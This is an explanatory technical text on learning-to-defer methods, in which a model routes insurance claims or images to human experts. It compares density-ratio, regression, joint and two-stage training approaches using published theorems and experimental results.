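With both temperatures at 0.5, the ratio is 0.864 for type B, 0.974 for type C and 0.991 for type A. Deferring claims with the lowest ratios first gives the order B, C, A, which is also the order of the gains. The two orders don't always match. A claim on which the model errs 4.5% of the time and the clerk 2% has a ratio of 0.978, so it is deferred after type C, even though its gain is 0.025 and type C's is 0.02. Equal temperatures slightly favour deferring claims that are difficult for both the model and the clerk.

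Unequal temperatures remove the distortion at one chosen price. If the developer picks the model's temperature so that *k* = τ*kₑ*, then ρ*(x)* ≤ τ is the same condition as

$$e_{\text{model}}(x)-e_{\text{expert}}(x)\ge\frac{1-\tau}{k}$$

This is the best rule when the penalty for deferring is (1 − τ)/*k*. For a penalty of 0.05 and an expert temperature of 0.5, the model's temperature should be about 0.57 and the threshold about 0.959. Soen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for losses that are either 0 or 1. For other losses, their bound contains an extra gap that usually isn't zero.

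Using each case's average loss in its weight would avoid the problem. The ratio would then depend only on the gain, and moving the threshold would give the best rule at every price. But to calculate these weights, the insurer would need the chance of error on each claim, and its archive has only one outcome per claim.

### Changing the price later

The price of deferral changes, for instance when clerks become busier. With a plug-in rule or a regression on the gain, the insurer can then move the threshold without refitting, because the price is used only when the decision is made.

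A directly trained score depends on the price used to fit it. For example, the model might err 2% of the time on one claim where the clerk never does, while on a second claim they err 40% and 39% of the time. A score fitted at a price of 0.05 ranks the second claim higher, because 0.40/0.44 is larger than 0.02/0.05. If the price falls to 0.015, the best rule defers the first claim and keeps the second. No threshold on the old score can do that, so the insurer has to refit the rule. Density-ratio rules have a similar limitation, because the right temperature depends on the price and changing it requires refitting. In the example above, the temperature should be 0.63 instead of 0.57 at a price of 0.10.

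This is why consistency, the property that minimising the surrogate loss with enough data also minimises the deferral loss, usually applies to one penalty for deferring at a time. Soen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, where each penalty has its own threshold. In practice, they fit one score and vary its threshold to evaluate it across all deferral rates. Regression avoids the limit only if its estimates are accurate for every case. A directly trained rule doesn't need that accuracy, so it is easier to learn from limited data.

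### How the methods compare

Soen and colleagues tested all of these approaches except threshold correction on CIFAR-100 and on MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and tissue slides (PathMNIST). The acting model and the expert were both ResNet image networks with between 8 and 56 layers, and the expert was typically the larger. The researchers trained both networks on clean data and on three damaged versions. One had random labels in the first 10 categories. Another had 500 images in each of the first 25 categories and only 50 in each of the others. In the third, the expert saw only 20% of the images outside its speciality. Each rule was a small network that took the acting model's output probabilities as input and was trained on separate, clean data. The researchers ran each experiment 11 times and plotted accuracy against deferral rate.

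On clean data, the methods performed similarly. The damaged versions separated them:

| Method | Results on damaged data |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Consistently worse than the density-ratio rules, and extremely poor with a specialist on skin lesions |
| Direct training (a two-stage loss) | Good on tissue slides below a deferral rate of about 30%, much worse above it, and extremely poor with a specialist on skin lesions |
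| Predicted expert confidence (MaxProb) | Clearly worse than the density-ratio rules, except with a specialist on tissue slides |
| Regression on the gain (Diff-01) | Best on CIFAR-100 with rare categories and with a specialist on skin lesions, though variable on the latter, but failed badly with a specialist on tissue slides |
| Density ratio | Best or second best overall, but one of its two versions also lost accuracy with a specialist on tissue slides |

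The density-ratio versions differ in how they score an answer. One uses generalised cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. The other uses the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The distance-based version did better in most settings, but in the one where it did worse, its results also varied more from run to run.

On this evidence, the density ratio with generalised cross-entropy is the most dependable choice, and regression on the gain is the most likely to overfit. Soen and colleagues suggest that regression failed on tissue slides because it overfit, and Jitkrittum and colleagues had observed such overfitting directly. Regression can still perform best, so an insurer with plenty of settled claims should try it and choose between the methods by their test-set results.

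This ranking is tentative, partly because Soen and colleagues designed the winning method. They also moved the threshold of one fitted score, which may have handicapped direct training because that method is exact only at the deferral price used in fitting. All the rules learned from clean labels, even when the two networks had learned from wrong ones, and an insurer with disputed claims would not have clean labels. Most importantly, every expert was a neural network of the same type as the acting model, whereas people make different kinds of mistakes and there are usually far fewer records of their decisions.

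### Several experts

With several experts, the rule needs a score for each option, including leaving the case with the model. Mao and colleagues train these scores with a weighted classification loss in which each option's weight is the total cost of all the other options. An option's cost is its loss, plus a fee if the option is an expert. Suppose the costs on one old claim were 0.50 for the model, 0.05 for a clerk and 0.20 for an engineer. The weights are then 0.25 for the model, 0.70 for the clerk and 0.55 for the engineer, so the lowest-cost option has the most influence on the scores. With one expert, this loss reduces to the two-part loss for direct training.

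The tests used three public datasets where the task was to predict a number. The figures are mean squared errors, averaged over three runs, with the model frozen and no penalty for consulting an expert.

| Dataset | Model alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 23.35 | 18.64 | 13.33 | 8.81 |
| Housing | 22.72 | 16.26 | 14.82 | 12.02 |
| Concrete | 120.20 | 114.73 | 44.46 | 36.75 |

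How much an extra expert helps depends heavily on the expert. On the concrete data, adding one expert barely reduced the error, and adding a second cut it by more than half. The housing results varied so much between runs (the standard deviation for the model alone was 7.68) that they provide little evidence about the effect of adding later experts.

The alternative is a cascade, which tries the options from cheapest to most expensive. Each model answers or passes the case on, and the developer sets a separate threshold for each step. A cascade can use the cheaper models' results on a case, but the developer pays for every step a hard case goes through. This matters little when the first models cost almost nothing, but it matters more with people, because a claim that a junior clerk reads and then passes to a senior one takes up both clerks' time.

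### Choosing what the expert sees

An expert's accuracy also depends on the information that comes with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to pick both an expert and a source of advice, such as a set of retrieved documents, before anyone has seen the advice. For each expert, the best policy finds the source with the lowest sum of expected mistakes and fee, with no advice as one of the options. It then adds each expert's own fee and picks the expert with the lowest total.

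Suppose a junior clerk costs 0.03, a senior clerk costs 0.08, and the insurer can buy an engineer's report for 0.04. The error rates are invented.

| Choice | Error | Fees | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior clerk alone | 12% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Junior clerk with report | 4% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Senior clerk alone | 5% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Senior clerk with report | 4% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Choosing the clerk and the report together gives the junior clerk with a report, at 0.11, whereas choosing the clerk first and then the report would give the senior clerk alone, at 0.13.

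One natural way to train such a rule is to multiply a training loss for the choice of expert by one for the choice of advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can select the wrong expert even with unlimited data. In their example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential training losses, however, the objective scores each expert at twice the square root of the product of these two values, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Training therefore favors the second expert, because the first is penalized for its high loss with advice that the best rule would not use.

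Treating each pair of expert and source as a separate option avoids this error, but it wastes data when advice is expensive to collect. Montreuil and colleagues instead pick one expert without advice as a reference, because its answer is available for every training case. They learn how often the reference is wrong, and how often each pair is wrong on the cases the reference gets right and on those it gets wrong. If the reference fails on 20% of cases, and a pair fails on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the pair's error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The rule then adds each pair's fees to its error and picks the pair with the lowest total.

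The 20% is calculated from all the records, including those without purchased advice. If the insurer buys a given report for a random quarter of its training claims, the variance of the estimated error in this example is about 19% lower than that of a plain average over the claims with reports, according to the paper's large-sample formula. The reduction is larger when the reference's mistakes better predict the pair's mistakes.

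In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, the method had the lowest average cost at every advice fee when training included all the advice, but the margins were small. On the factual claims, it cost 0.576, compared with 0.584 for the method that treats every pair as a separate option. With a fixed budget for training advice, collecting advice from one source for many cases usually gave a lower cost than collecting it from every source for a few cases (0.256 versus 0.263 on the fraud data, with 8,000 pieces of advice). These results may slightly overstate the method's performance because they come from the development data, which the researchers also used to choose the reference expert.

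## Why can training both parts together do better?

Joint training can do better because it changes which mistakes the acting model makes. A model trained on its own learns from every case, including those the expert will later handle. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it give up accuracy on those cases to gain accuracy on the ones it keeps. This only helps if the model could not have done well on all the cases at once.

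### "Defer" as one more answer

If the insurer owns its model's weights and has a clerk's decision for every claim in its training data, it can use Mozannar and Sontag's method.

1. The network computes three scores for each claim: one for "approve", one for "refuse" and one for the added "defer" output.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one.
3. The loss falls as the share of the correct answer rises. If the clerk also decided the claim correctly, the loss falls as the share of "defer" rises too.
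4. The developer adjusts all the weights at once to lower the average loss.
5. On a new claim, the system defers if "defer" has the highest score. Otherwise it gives whichever answer scores higher.

For a deferral cost of zero, the loss on one claim is

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}$$

Here *gᵢ(x)* is the score of output *i*, *p_y* is the correct answer's share, and *p_⊥* is the share of "defer". The second term is included only if the clerk's answer *m* was right.

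Over many similar claims, the average loss is lowest when each output's share is proportional to how often that output was right. For type B claims that look valid, "approve" is right on 80%, "refuse" on 20% and the clerk on 95%. Dividing these rates by their total, 1.95, gives shares of 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49, so the system defers. "Defer" gets the largest share exactly when the clerk is right more often than the model's best answer. This is the best rule when the price of deferring is zero. The clerk in the example is slightly better on all three types, so at that price every claim would go to the clerk.

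*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still starts from the same combined loss and the same ideal pair of model and rule.

### What a price does to the training

Consultations usually cost something, and Mozannar and Sontag's general loss allows for that. Each output has a weight equal to the highest cost of any output on that claim minus its own cost. At a price of 0.05, the weights are:

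| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk was right | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Clerk was wrong | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The 0.05 in the second row means that training gives every wrong answer a small weight on claims where the clerk is no help. This hardly matters with two possible answers. With 100, the 99 wrong answers have a combined weight of 4.95 against 1.05 for the correct one, so the ideal share of the correct answer falls to 17.5%. The correct answer still ranks first in theory, but a real network trained on limited data can easily confuse it with another.

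*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) attributes this diagnosis to Narasimhan and colleagues, who found that the price acts as unwanted label smoothing, moving part of the training target from the correct answer to the others. Their threshold correction therefore adds the price only after training. Liu and colleagues later found a one-stage loss that removes the unwanted term.

A second problem arises even when deferring carries no penalty. *One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes prediction and allocation as entangled in a single scoring function. Because the shares add up to one, a larger share for "defer" leaves less for the answers. The ideal share of the correct answer is at most one half with one expert who is always right, and at most one eleventh with ten such experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports that even redundant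 experts can make the classifier underfit (learn less than it could) in this way, and proposes a loss that does not put answers and experts in one list.

### A yes-or-no question for each output

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, keep the same scores but train each as a separate yes-or-no classifier. With φ*(z)* = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as before, their loss is equivalent to

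$$\varphi(g_y)+\sum_{y'\neq y}\varphi(-g_{y'})+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\varphi(g_\perp)+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\varphi(-g_\perp)$$

The first two parts train the network to give the correct answer a high score and the others low scores. The last two train the "defer" output to predict whether the clerk will be right. As before, the system defers when the "defer" score is at least as high as every other score.

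They made the change because the softmax version estimates the clerk's accuracy poorly. In theory, *p_⊥/(1 − p_⊥)* is the probability that the clerk is right. For the type B claims above, it is 0.49/0.51, or 0.95. But training doesn't keep the share of "defer" below one half, and at a share of 0.6 the estimate is 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Even when capped at 1, it was off by 7.58 percentage points on average, compared with 3.01 for the one-versus-all version.

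A system with impossible probabilities can still defer the right cases, because only the order of the scores matters. The probabilities become important when an insurer wants to change the price after training, or to tell a manager how many mistakes to expect from the clerks. The one-versus-all version, however, doesn't produce a full set of probabilities over the possible answers, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that it may perform poorly when data are scarce or some categories are rare. A non-zero price also introduces label smoothing in this version.

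### What the model gains by neglecting some claims

With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, training both parts together would not beat a two-stage design. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal classifier in a deferral system chooses the most likely answer for every case, just as it would without an expert. Ordinary training aims for the same classifier, so the developer could train it alone, freeze it and add the best deferral rule, and the system would perform just as well.

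Their example of a limited model has two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and a straight line separates the answers well in the smaller one. A single line trained on all the cases is fitted to both groups and probably separates the answers in neither. The best system separates the groups with one straight line, sends the larger group to the expert, and fits the classifier's line to the smaller group only.

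The same can happen with the insurer's claims. Suppose, again with invented figures, that joint training produces a model that errs on 4% of type A claims, 60% of type B and 30% of type C.

| | Type A (60% of claims) | Type B (25%) | Type C (15%) | Alone | With type B deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4% | 20% | 40% | 13.4% | 9.65% |
| Jointly trained model | 4% | 60% | 30% | 21.9% | 8.15% |

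On its own, the jointly trained model is much less accurate than the separately trained one, and on type B it does worse than a coin toss. This does no harm as long as the clerks handle type B. The system as a whole makes 150 fewer mistakes per 10,000 claims, with the entire reduction on type C. This lowers the deferral loss from 0.109 to 0.094 at a deferral penalty of 0.05.

Joint training helps only if the clerks have time for most of the type B claims. If they can handle only half of them, the jointly trained system makes about 1,500 mistakes per 10,000 claims and the ordinary one about 1,150. The two systems make equally many mistakes when the clerks handle 85% of type B claims. An insurer whose staffing varies may therefore prefer the ordinary model even if it could afford joint training.

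The example also assumes that type C errors come partly from the model's limits. If disputed accidents are hard because the claim file doesn't contain the facts, the error on type C stays at 40% no matter how the developer trains the model.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar observed such a shift in real networks in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020). In a five-category task, joint training raised the model's own error on one category but lowered the error of the model and the human together. In CAMELYON16, a set of tissue slides for detecting the spread of breast cancer, over 68% of the human errors fell in a region with 10% of the cases. The separately trained model had a 29% error rate there, while the jointly trained model made no errors.

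Joint training does not produce this shift automatically. Mozannar and Sontag's loss still trains the network to give the correct answer on claims that the clerk gets right, so they multiply the first term of the loss by a factor α on those claims. At α = 1 the loss is unchanged, and at α = 0 the network learns its answers only from claims that the clerk got wrong.

They tested this on artificial data much like the two-group example. In each of 200 trials, they drew two groups of cases at random in ten dimensions, with 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. The model and the rule could only use straight boundaries. With α = 0, joint training was 6.39 percentage points more accurate on average (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) than a two-stage method that compared the confidence of two separately trained linear models. Joint training was about as accurate as an oracle that knew which group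 each training case belonged to. With α at 0.5 or 1, it only matched the two-stage method.

This is awkward for the theory, because the loss is consistent only when α = 1. Consistency concerns an unrestricted choice of models, whereas joint training helps when that choice is restricted. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* cites a 2023 proof that the usual joint losses also lack a more relevant property, realizable H-consistency. Even if some available pair of model and rule makes no mistakes, minimising one of these losses over the available pairs may not find it. A developer with a small model should therefore tune α on held-out data and not expect the standard loss to find the best division of labour.

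### When a model trained for every case is not the best one to keep

Okati and colleagues give a condition under which a model trained to handle everything is suboptimal once an expert takes some of the cases. Take the best model for full automation, with weights θ₀, and the best deferral rule *r* for it. Their Proposition 4 states that some other model does better with deferral if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(h_\theta(x),y)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0}\neq 0$$

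The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss on a case would change if the developer altered each weight slightly. The condition is that these effects don't cancel out across the deferred cases.

Training for full automation stops when no small change in the weights lowers the average loss, so the effects of any such change add up to zero over all cases. Suppose that raising one weight would increase the loss on type B by three units and reduce it on types A and C by a total of three units. Training for full automation leaves that weight unchanged because the effects cancel. Once the clerks take type B, only the reduction on types A and C remains, so the developer should raise the weight.

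The condition fails if the deferred cases balance among themselves, for example when the model already fits type B as well as the information allows and no weight change would improve the fit. The proposition therefore agrees with the capacity argument that a model without trade-offs between cases has nothing to gain from joint training. It does not show how large the gain is, and it applies to a smooth loss, such as squared error, rather than a count of mistakes.

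Okati and colleagues use this result to design a joint training method without a "defer" output. The algorithm ranks the training cases in each batch by the model's loss minus the expert's and sets aside those where the expert has the largest advantage, up to the cap on deferrals. It updates the model's weights using only the remaining cases, then repeats the process with the updated model. Under mild conditions, each round improves the system. After training, a developer still has to fit a separate rule to decide which new cases to defer.

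Their artificial experiment shows the effect. They drew 72 points between −3 and 3 and divided that range into four equal intervals. The correct answers came from a gentle S-shaped curve and a steep one in alternating intervals, but the model could learn only a single S-shaped curve. The simulated expert gave the correct answer plus random noise, with more noise in the two gentle intervals. There was no cap on deferrals. The table shows the average squared error.

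| Model trained for | Deferral rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | None | 0.0053 |
| All cases | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| The cases it keeps | Best for the model trained on all cases | 0.0031 |
| The cases it keeps | Best for this model | 0.0009 |

The expert's noise is lower on the steep intervals, so the best division of labour is for the model to learn the gentle curve and leave the steep intervals to the expert. That would give an expected loss of about 0.00075, close to the 0.0009 that joint training achieved. A deferral rule on the frozen model reduces the loss from 0.0053 to 0.0020, which is three quarters of the improvement from joint training. This proportion is weak evidence about real systems, because the example has so few points and its model has only one adjustable number.

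The third row combines the jointly trained model with the old rule. Its loss of 0.0031 is higher than the 0.0020 of the ordinary model with the same rule, because the old rule leaves the new model with some cases that it never learned to predict. A model and its deferral rule therefore have to change together. A company that receives a jointly trained model and replaces its rule with a simple threshold could end up with a worse system than if it had used an ordinary model. A two-stage design has the same risk. If a provider updates the model behind an interface, its mistakes may move to different cases, and a rule fitted to the old version may keep cases it should defer.

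### How large can the gap get?

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) sets bounds on the loss from training in two stages, using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of yes-or-no models is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen.

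Write *d(H)* for the VC dimension of the available models, *d(R)* for that of the available rules, and Δ for the gap in deferral loss between two-stage and joint training. The developer is assumed to have unlimited data and to find the best solution each time. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\frac{1}{d(H)+1}\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ \frac{d(R)}{d(H)},\qquad \Delta=\inf_{H,R}\ \sup_{\text{data, expert}}\big[L(\hat h,\hat r)-L(h^*,r^*)\big]$$

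The pair with hats comes from two-stage training and the pair with stars from joint training. The "sup" is taken over data and experts, so it gives the worst case for two-stage training. The "inf" is taken over all classes of models and rules with the given VC dimensions, so it gives the mildest such worst case.

| *d(H)* | *d(R)* | Gap at least | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 100% |
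| 100 | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The lower bound comes from a small example. Four kinds of claim sit at the corners of a square, with valid claims at two opposite corners and invalid ones at the other two. A straight line can classify any three kinds correctly but not all four. Suppose the kinds make up 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% of claims. Ordinary training misclassifies the rarest kind, since that gives the lowest error. If the clerk is also wrong on that kind but right on the 26% kind, even the best deferral rule leaves an error of 24%. Joint training would instead produce a model that misclassifies the 26% kind and a rule that sends those claims to the clerk, for an error of zero. The gap approaches 25% as the shares become more equal.

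A model that pays up to 100 specific claims on a list and refuses all others illustrates the upper bound. The rule can send up to five specific claims to the clerk. Two-stage training fills at most five places on the list with claims the clerk will decide anyway. Joint training can give those places to other claims, but these are the five least valuable of 100, so they account for at most 5% of the total value.

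### What the bounds mean for a foundation model

The theorem is too weak to establish that freezing a particular network loses almost no performance, even if the network is very large. The table seems to suggest this for very large models in general, because their VC dimension is enormous. Charusaie and colleagues similarly conclude that, for a rich enough model class, training the classifier may not require knowledge of the human's performance, although deferral itself can still be useful.

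One reason is that the upper bound holds for the best pair of classes with the given dimensions, and the proof uses the specially built lists described above. Other classes can do much worse. For example, a model might be able to memorise a million cases about other subjects but only draw a straight line through insurance claims. Its VC dimension is at least a million, so with a straight-line rule the upper bound is 0.0003%. It would still lose 24 percentage points on the four kinds of claim if it were frozen.

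The lower bound is stated for every class of models, but its proof assumes that the class can fit any *d(H)* of the *d(H)* + 1 cases. Straight lines can do this for the four corners, but a VC dimension of *d(H)* does not guarantee it. For example, a model that stores a separate answer for each of 100 claims and refuses all others has a VC dimension of 100. Its answer on one claim never affects its answer on another, so freezing it loses no accuracy compared with joint training, whatever the data or the expert. The benefit of joint training depends on whether improving the model on the cases it keeps would make it worse on others, and the number of weights doesn't determine that.

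The theorem also assumes that the first stage produced the best model in the class for the deployer's own task. A foundation model was trained on something much broader, so freezing it can raise the insurer's error rate in two ways. The model misses out on fine-tuning for the insurer's claims and on joint training with the deferral rule, and the theorem concerns only the second loss. Suppose an off-the-shelf model errs on 7% of type A claims, 25% of type B and 42% of type C. With type B deferred, the system errs on 11.75% of claims. Ordinary fine-tuning on the insurer's claims might reduce this to 9.65%, and joint training to 8.15%. Freezing would then add 3.6 percentage points of error, of which 2.1 are unrelated to deferral.

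Okati and colleagues' Proposition 5 covers a model trained for some other purpose. If the effects of a small weight change don't cancel out over the cases the model keeps, better weights exist. This condition almost certainly holds for a foundation model on a narrow task, but the proposition doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of loss either. An insurer that can fine-tune should therefore compare frozen, ordinarily fine-tuned and jointly trained systems before crediting any improvement to joint training.

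### Where two stages need fewer expert decisions

The comparison so far assumed unlimited data. In practice, an insurer may have a million settled claims but independent decisions from a clerk for only 10,000 of them. Basic joint training can use only those 10,000, while a two-stage design can train the model on the full million and needs the 10,000 only for the deferral rule.

Charusaie and colleagues' Proposition 1 puts this into a bound. Let *nᵤ* be the number of cases without an expert decision and *nₗ* the number with one. With high probability, the deferral loss exceeds the best possible by at most

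$$\text{two-stage: }\ \mathfrak{R}_{n_u}(H)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_{n_l}(R)+\dots\qquad\text{joint: }\ \mathfrak{R}_{n_l}(H)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_{n_l}(R)+\dots$$

Here ℜₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on *n* cases and usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The dots stand for smaller terms that depend on the expert's error rate and the required certainty. The only important difference is in the first term, which is about ten times smaller for the two-stage design when that design has a hundred times as many claims.

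This advantage of two-stage training is limited. The proposition assumes that the class contains the best possible classifier, in which case joint training has no capacity advantage. It also compares upper bounds, so it shows that two-stage training can need less data but not that it always does. The rule has to learn from the same 10,000 claims under either method. Both methods need on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² expert decisions to bring the excess loss below ε, so halving the excess takes slightly more than four times as many.

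Mozannar and Sontag argue instead for joint training, because a two-stage method has to learn two sets of weights, one to answer and one to predict the expert's errors. Their method does both jobs with a single network. They also suggest a way to use the million claims in joint training. The developer first trains a classifier on the 10,000 claims to predict whether the clerk will be wrong, then uses its predictions in place of the missing decisions.

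Choosing which claims the clerk sees can reduce the number of labels either design needs. Charusaie and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps every candidate predictor of the clerk's mistakes that agrees with the answers so far, and asks for a decision only on claims where the candidates disagree. The number of expert decisions then grows with log(1/ε), up to further logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε². They prove this only under the strong assumptions that some available pair of model and rule makes no mistakes and that the clerk's mistakes follow exactly from the information in the claim. Two clerks who decide the same claim differently violate the second assumption, so an insurer should expect a smaller reduction.

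## How much accuracy is lost in experiments?

In experiments on photographs, X-rays and tweets, two-stage systems were usually less accurate than jointly trained ones, but by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The gap was larger with very little training data. Two-stage systems did better when experts had decided only a small share of the cases, or when each consultation carried a high penalty. Most of these comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's foundation models.

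### An expert who knows some of the categories

Mozannar and Sontag compared the two designs on photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. Their two-stage system again compared the confidence of two separately trained models. This time both were neural networks, one to classify the photographs and one to predict whether the expert would be right. The joint system was a single network with their "defer" output. There was no penalty for consulting the expert.

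The expert was a simulation that knew some categories and guessed at random on the others. On the categories it knew, it was right 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94% of the time on CIFAR-100. The researchers deliberately kept the CIFAR-10 network weak. It was right 90.47% of the time by itself, while a well-tuned network of that type reaches 96.2%. The CIFAR-100 network was right 79.28% of the time. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that each whole system got right. As in the previous section, the factor α reduces the weight of pictures that the expert gets right.

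| Categories the expert knows | CIFAR-10, two-stage | CIFAR-10, joint (α = 1) | CIFAR-10, joint (α = 0.5) | CIFAR-100, two-stage | CIFAR-100, joint (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.47 | 90.41 | 90.92 | 78.48 | 78.67 |
| 30% | 90.71 | 91.47 | 91.94 | 79.67 | 81.02 |
| 50% | 92.52 | 93.40 | 93.66 | 81.92 | 83.80 |
| 70% | 95.50 | 96.49 | 97.11 | 85.15 | 87.58 |
| 90% | 98.05 | 97.70 | 99.00 | 90.31 | 91.81 |
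| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.74 | 94.59 |

Joint training helped most when the expert knew many of the categories but not all of them. When the expert knew 70% of the CIFAR-100 categories, it removed about a sixth of the mistakes. The gap nearly disappears at both ends of the table, because an expert who knows 10% of the categories has little to contribute, and with one who is equally good at everything, there is no category the network can safely learn less well. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, because the researchers report one figure per setting without error bars.

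About half of the joint system's advantage on CIFAR-10 came from tuning α. Over all ten settings, the joint system beat the two-stage system by an average of 1.0 point with α at 0.5 and 0.45 points with the standard loss. With the standard loss, it did slightly worse than the two-stage system in three settings.

These figures probably overstate the accuracy lost by freezing the model, because the two-stage system also had a weak deferral rule. In the CIFAR-100 test where the expert knew 70 categories, the expert was right on 71% of the pictures that the two-stage system deferred. Since the expert was 94% accurate on known categories, about a quarter of those pictures must have come from categories it did not know, compared with about 11% for the joint system and 30% for random deferral. A better post-hoc rule on the same frozen network might have recovered some of that accuracy, although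 pictures that confuse the network are also hard to assign to a category.

A poor training objective can reduce accuracy more than freezing the model does. Mozannar and Sontag also tested their own version of the loss that Madras and colleagues had proposed. When the expert knew seven or fewer CIFAR-10 categories, the system almost never deferred and its accuracy stayed at 90.40%. At seven categories, this was five points below the two-stage system. The network's loss on its training images had fallen to almost zero while the expert's had not, so deferring looked worse than it was. Fitting a post-hoc rule to the model's own training data risks the same failure.

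### When training data are scarce

The largest gap in these experiments appeared when Mozannar and Sontag cut the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 2,000. With an expert who knew five categories, the joint system was right on 70.12% of the test images and the two-stage system on 62.33%.

Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to the two-stage method's need to train two networks. The deferral rate also seems to have mattered. The two-stage system kept 73% of the pictures and got 59% of those right, while the joint system kept 36% and got 72% right. The expert was about 70% accurate on the deferred pictures for both systems, so the joint system gained mainly by deferring more. A network that has memorised a small training set tends to be overconfident, and Mozannar and Sontag do not mention correcting the confidence scores in this test. An insurer with a frozen model could easily make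 that correction.

With all 50,000 pictures, the two systems kept nearly the same share (71% and 72%), but the joint system was right on 95.4% of the pictures it kept and the two-stage system on 92.5%. The joint system's remaining advantage therefore came from a better match between the network's abilities and the pictures it kept.

### The price can reverse the result

CIFAR10H contains about fifty human answers for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert by drawing one of these answers at random per picture, and this expert was right 95.22% of the time. They used 5,000 of the pictures for training and 5,000 for testing. Another 50,000 pictures had correct labels but no human answers, so for the joint system they used predictions of whether a person would be right. The results are averages over ten random splits.

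| System | Right overall | Share kept by the model | Right on the kept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.20% |
| Two-stage | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |
| A person answering everything | 95.22% | 0% | – |

The two-stage system was no more accurate than a person working alone, although it needed that person for only a fifth of the pictures. The joint system made 1.2 percentage points fewer mistakes but deferred 27.8 points more pictures, so it has the lower deferral loss only if the penalty per consultation is below about 0.043. At a penalty of 0.05, the two-stage system has a slightly lower loss, 0.059 against 0.061. Both systems were built with no consultation penalty and would have behaved differently if built with a penalty of 0.05, but the example shows that comparing accuracy alone can be misleading when systems defer at different rates.

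Comparing systems at the same deferral rate avoids this problem. Mozannar and Sontag did this on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist and five conditions to detect. They measured AUROC, the chance that a system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Both versions started from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The two-stage version trained on the X-rays for four epochs with an ordinary loss, while the joint version used the ordinary loss for three epochs and the joint loss for one. The researchers also corrected the two-stage system's confidence scores, so overconfidence is a less likely explanation.

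When the radiologist was always right on X-rays showing a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and right 70% of the time on the rest, the joint system's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher, depending on the condition. Its AUROC averaged over all deferral rates was 0.007 to 0.027 higher. Mozannar and Sontag report that the advantage grows as the radiologist's accuracy becomes more uneven, but the pattern is weak. Averaged over deferral rates and the five conditions, the gain was 0.011 with a radiologist who was right 70% of the time on every X-ray, 0.015 with the radiologist described above, and 0.013 when accuracy without a support device fell to 50%.

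### The same tweets, two results

Mozannar and Sontag found almost no difference on 24,783 tweets, which a network labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They simulated a moderator whose accuracy depended on whether a tweet was in African-American English. The last column shows a benchmark that used the moderator's exact accuracy on each group.

| Simulated moderator | Two-stage | Joint | Benchmark |
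|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both groups | 93.22% | 93.36% | 93.57% |
| Less accurate on African-American English | 92.42% | 92.91% | 93.22% |
| Less accurate on other tweets | 90.60% | 90.42% | 91.09% |

The benchmark is a two-stage system. The researchers trained its network in the ordinary way, without the moderator's decisions, and then applied the best deferral rule. This system beat joint training in all three cases, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, so in this test knowing the moderator's strengths helped more than adapting the network to them. A real insurer never knows its clerks' strengths this exactly, but it can get closer by collecting more of their decisions.

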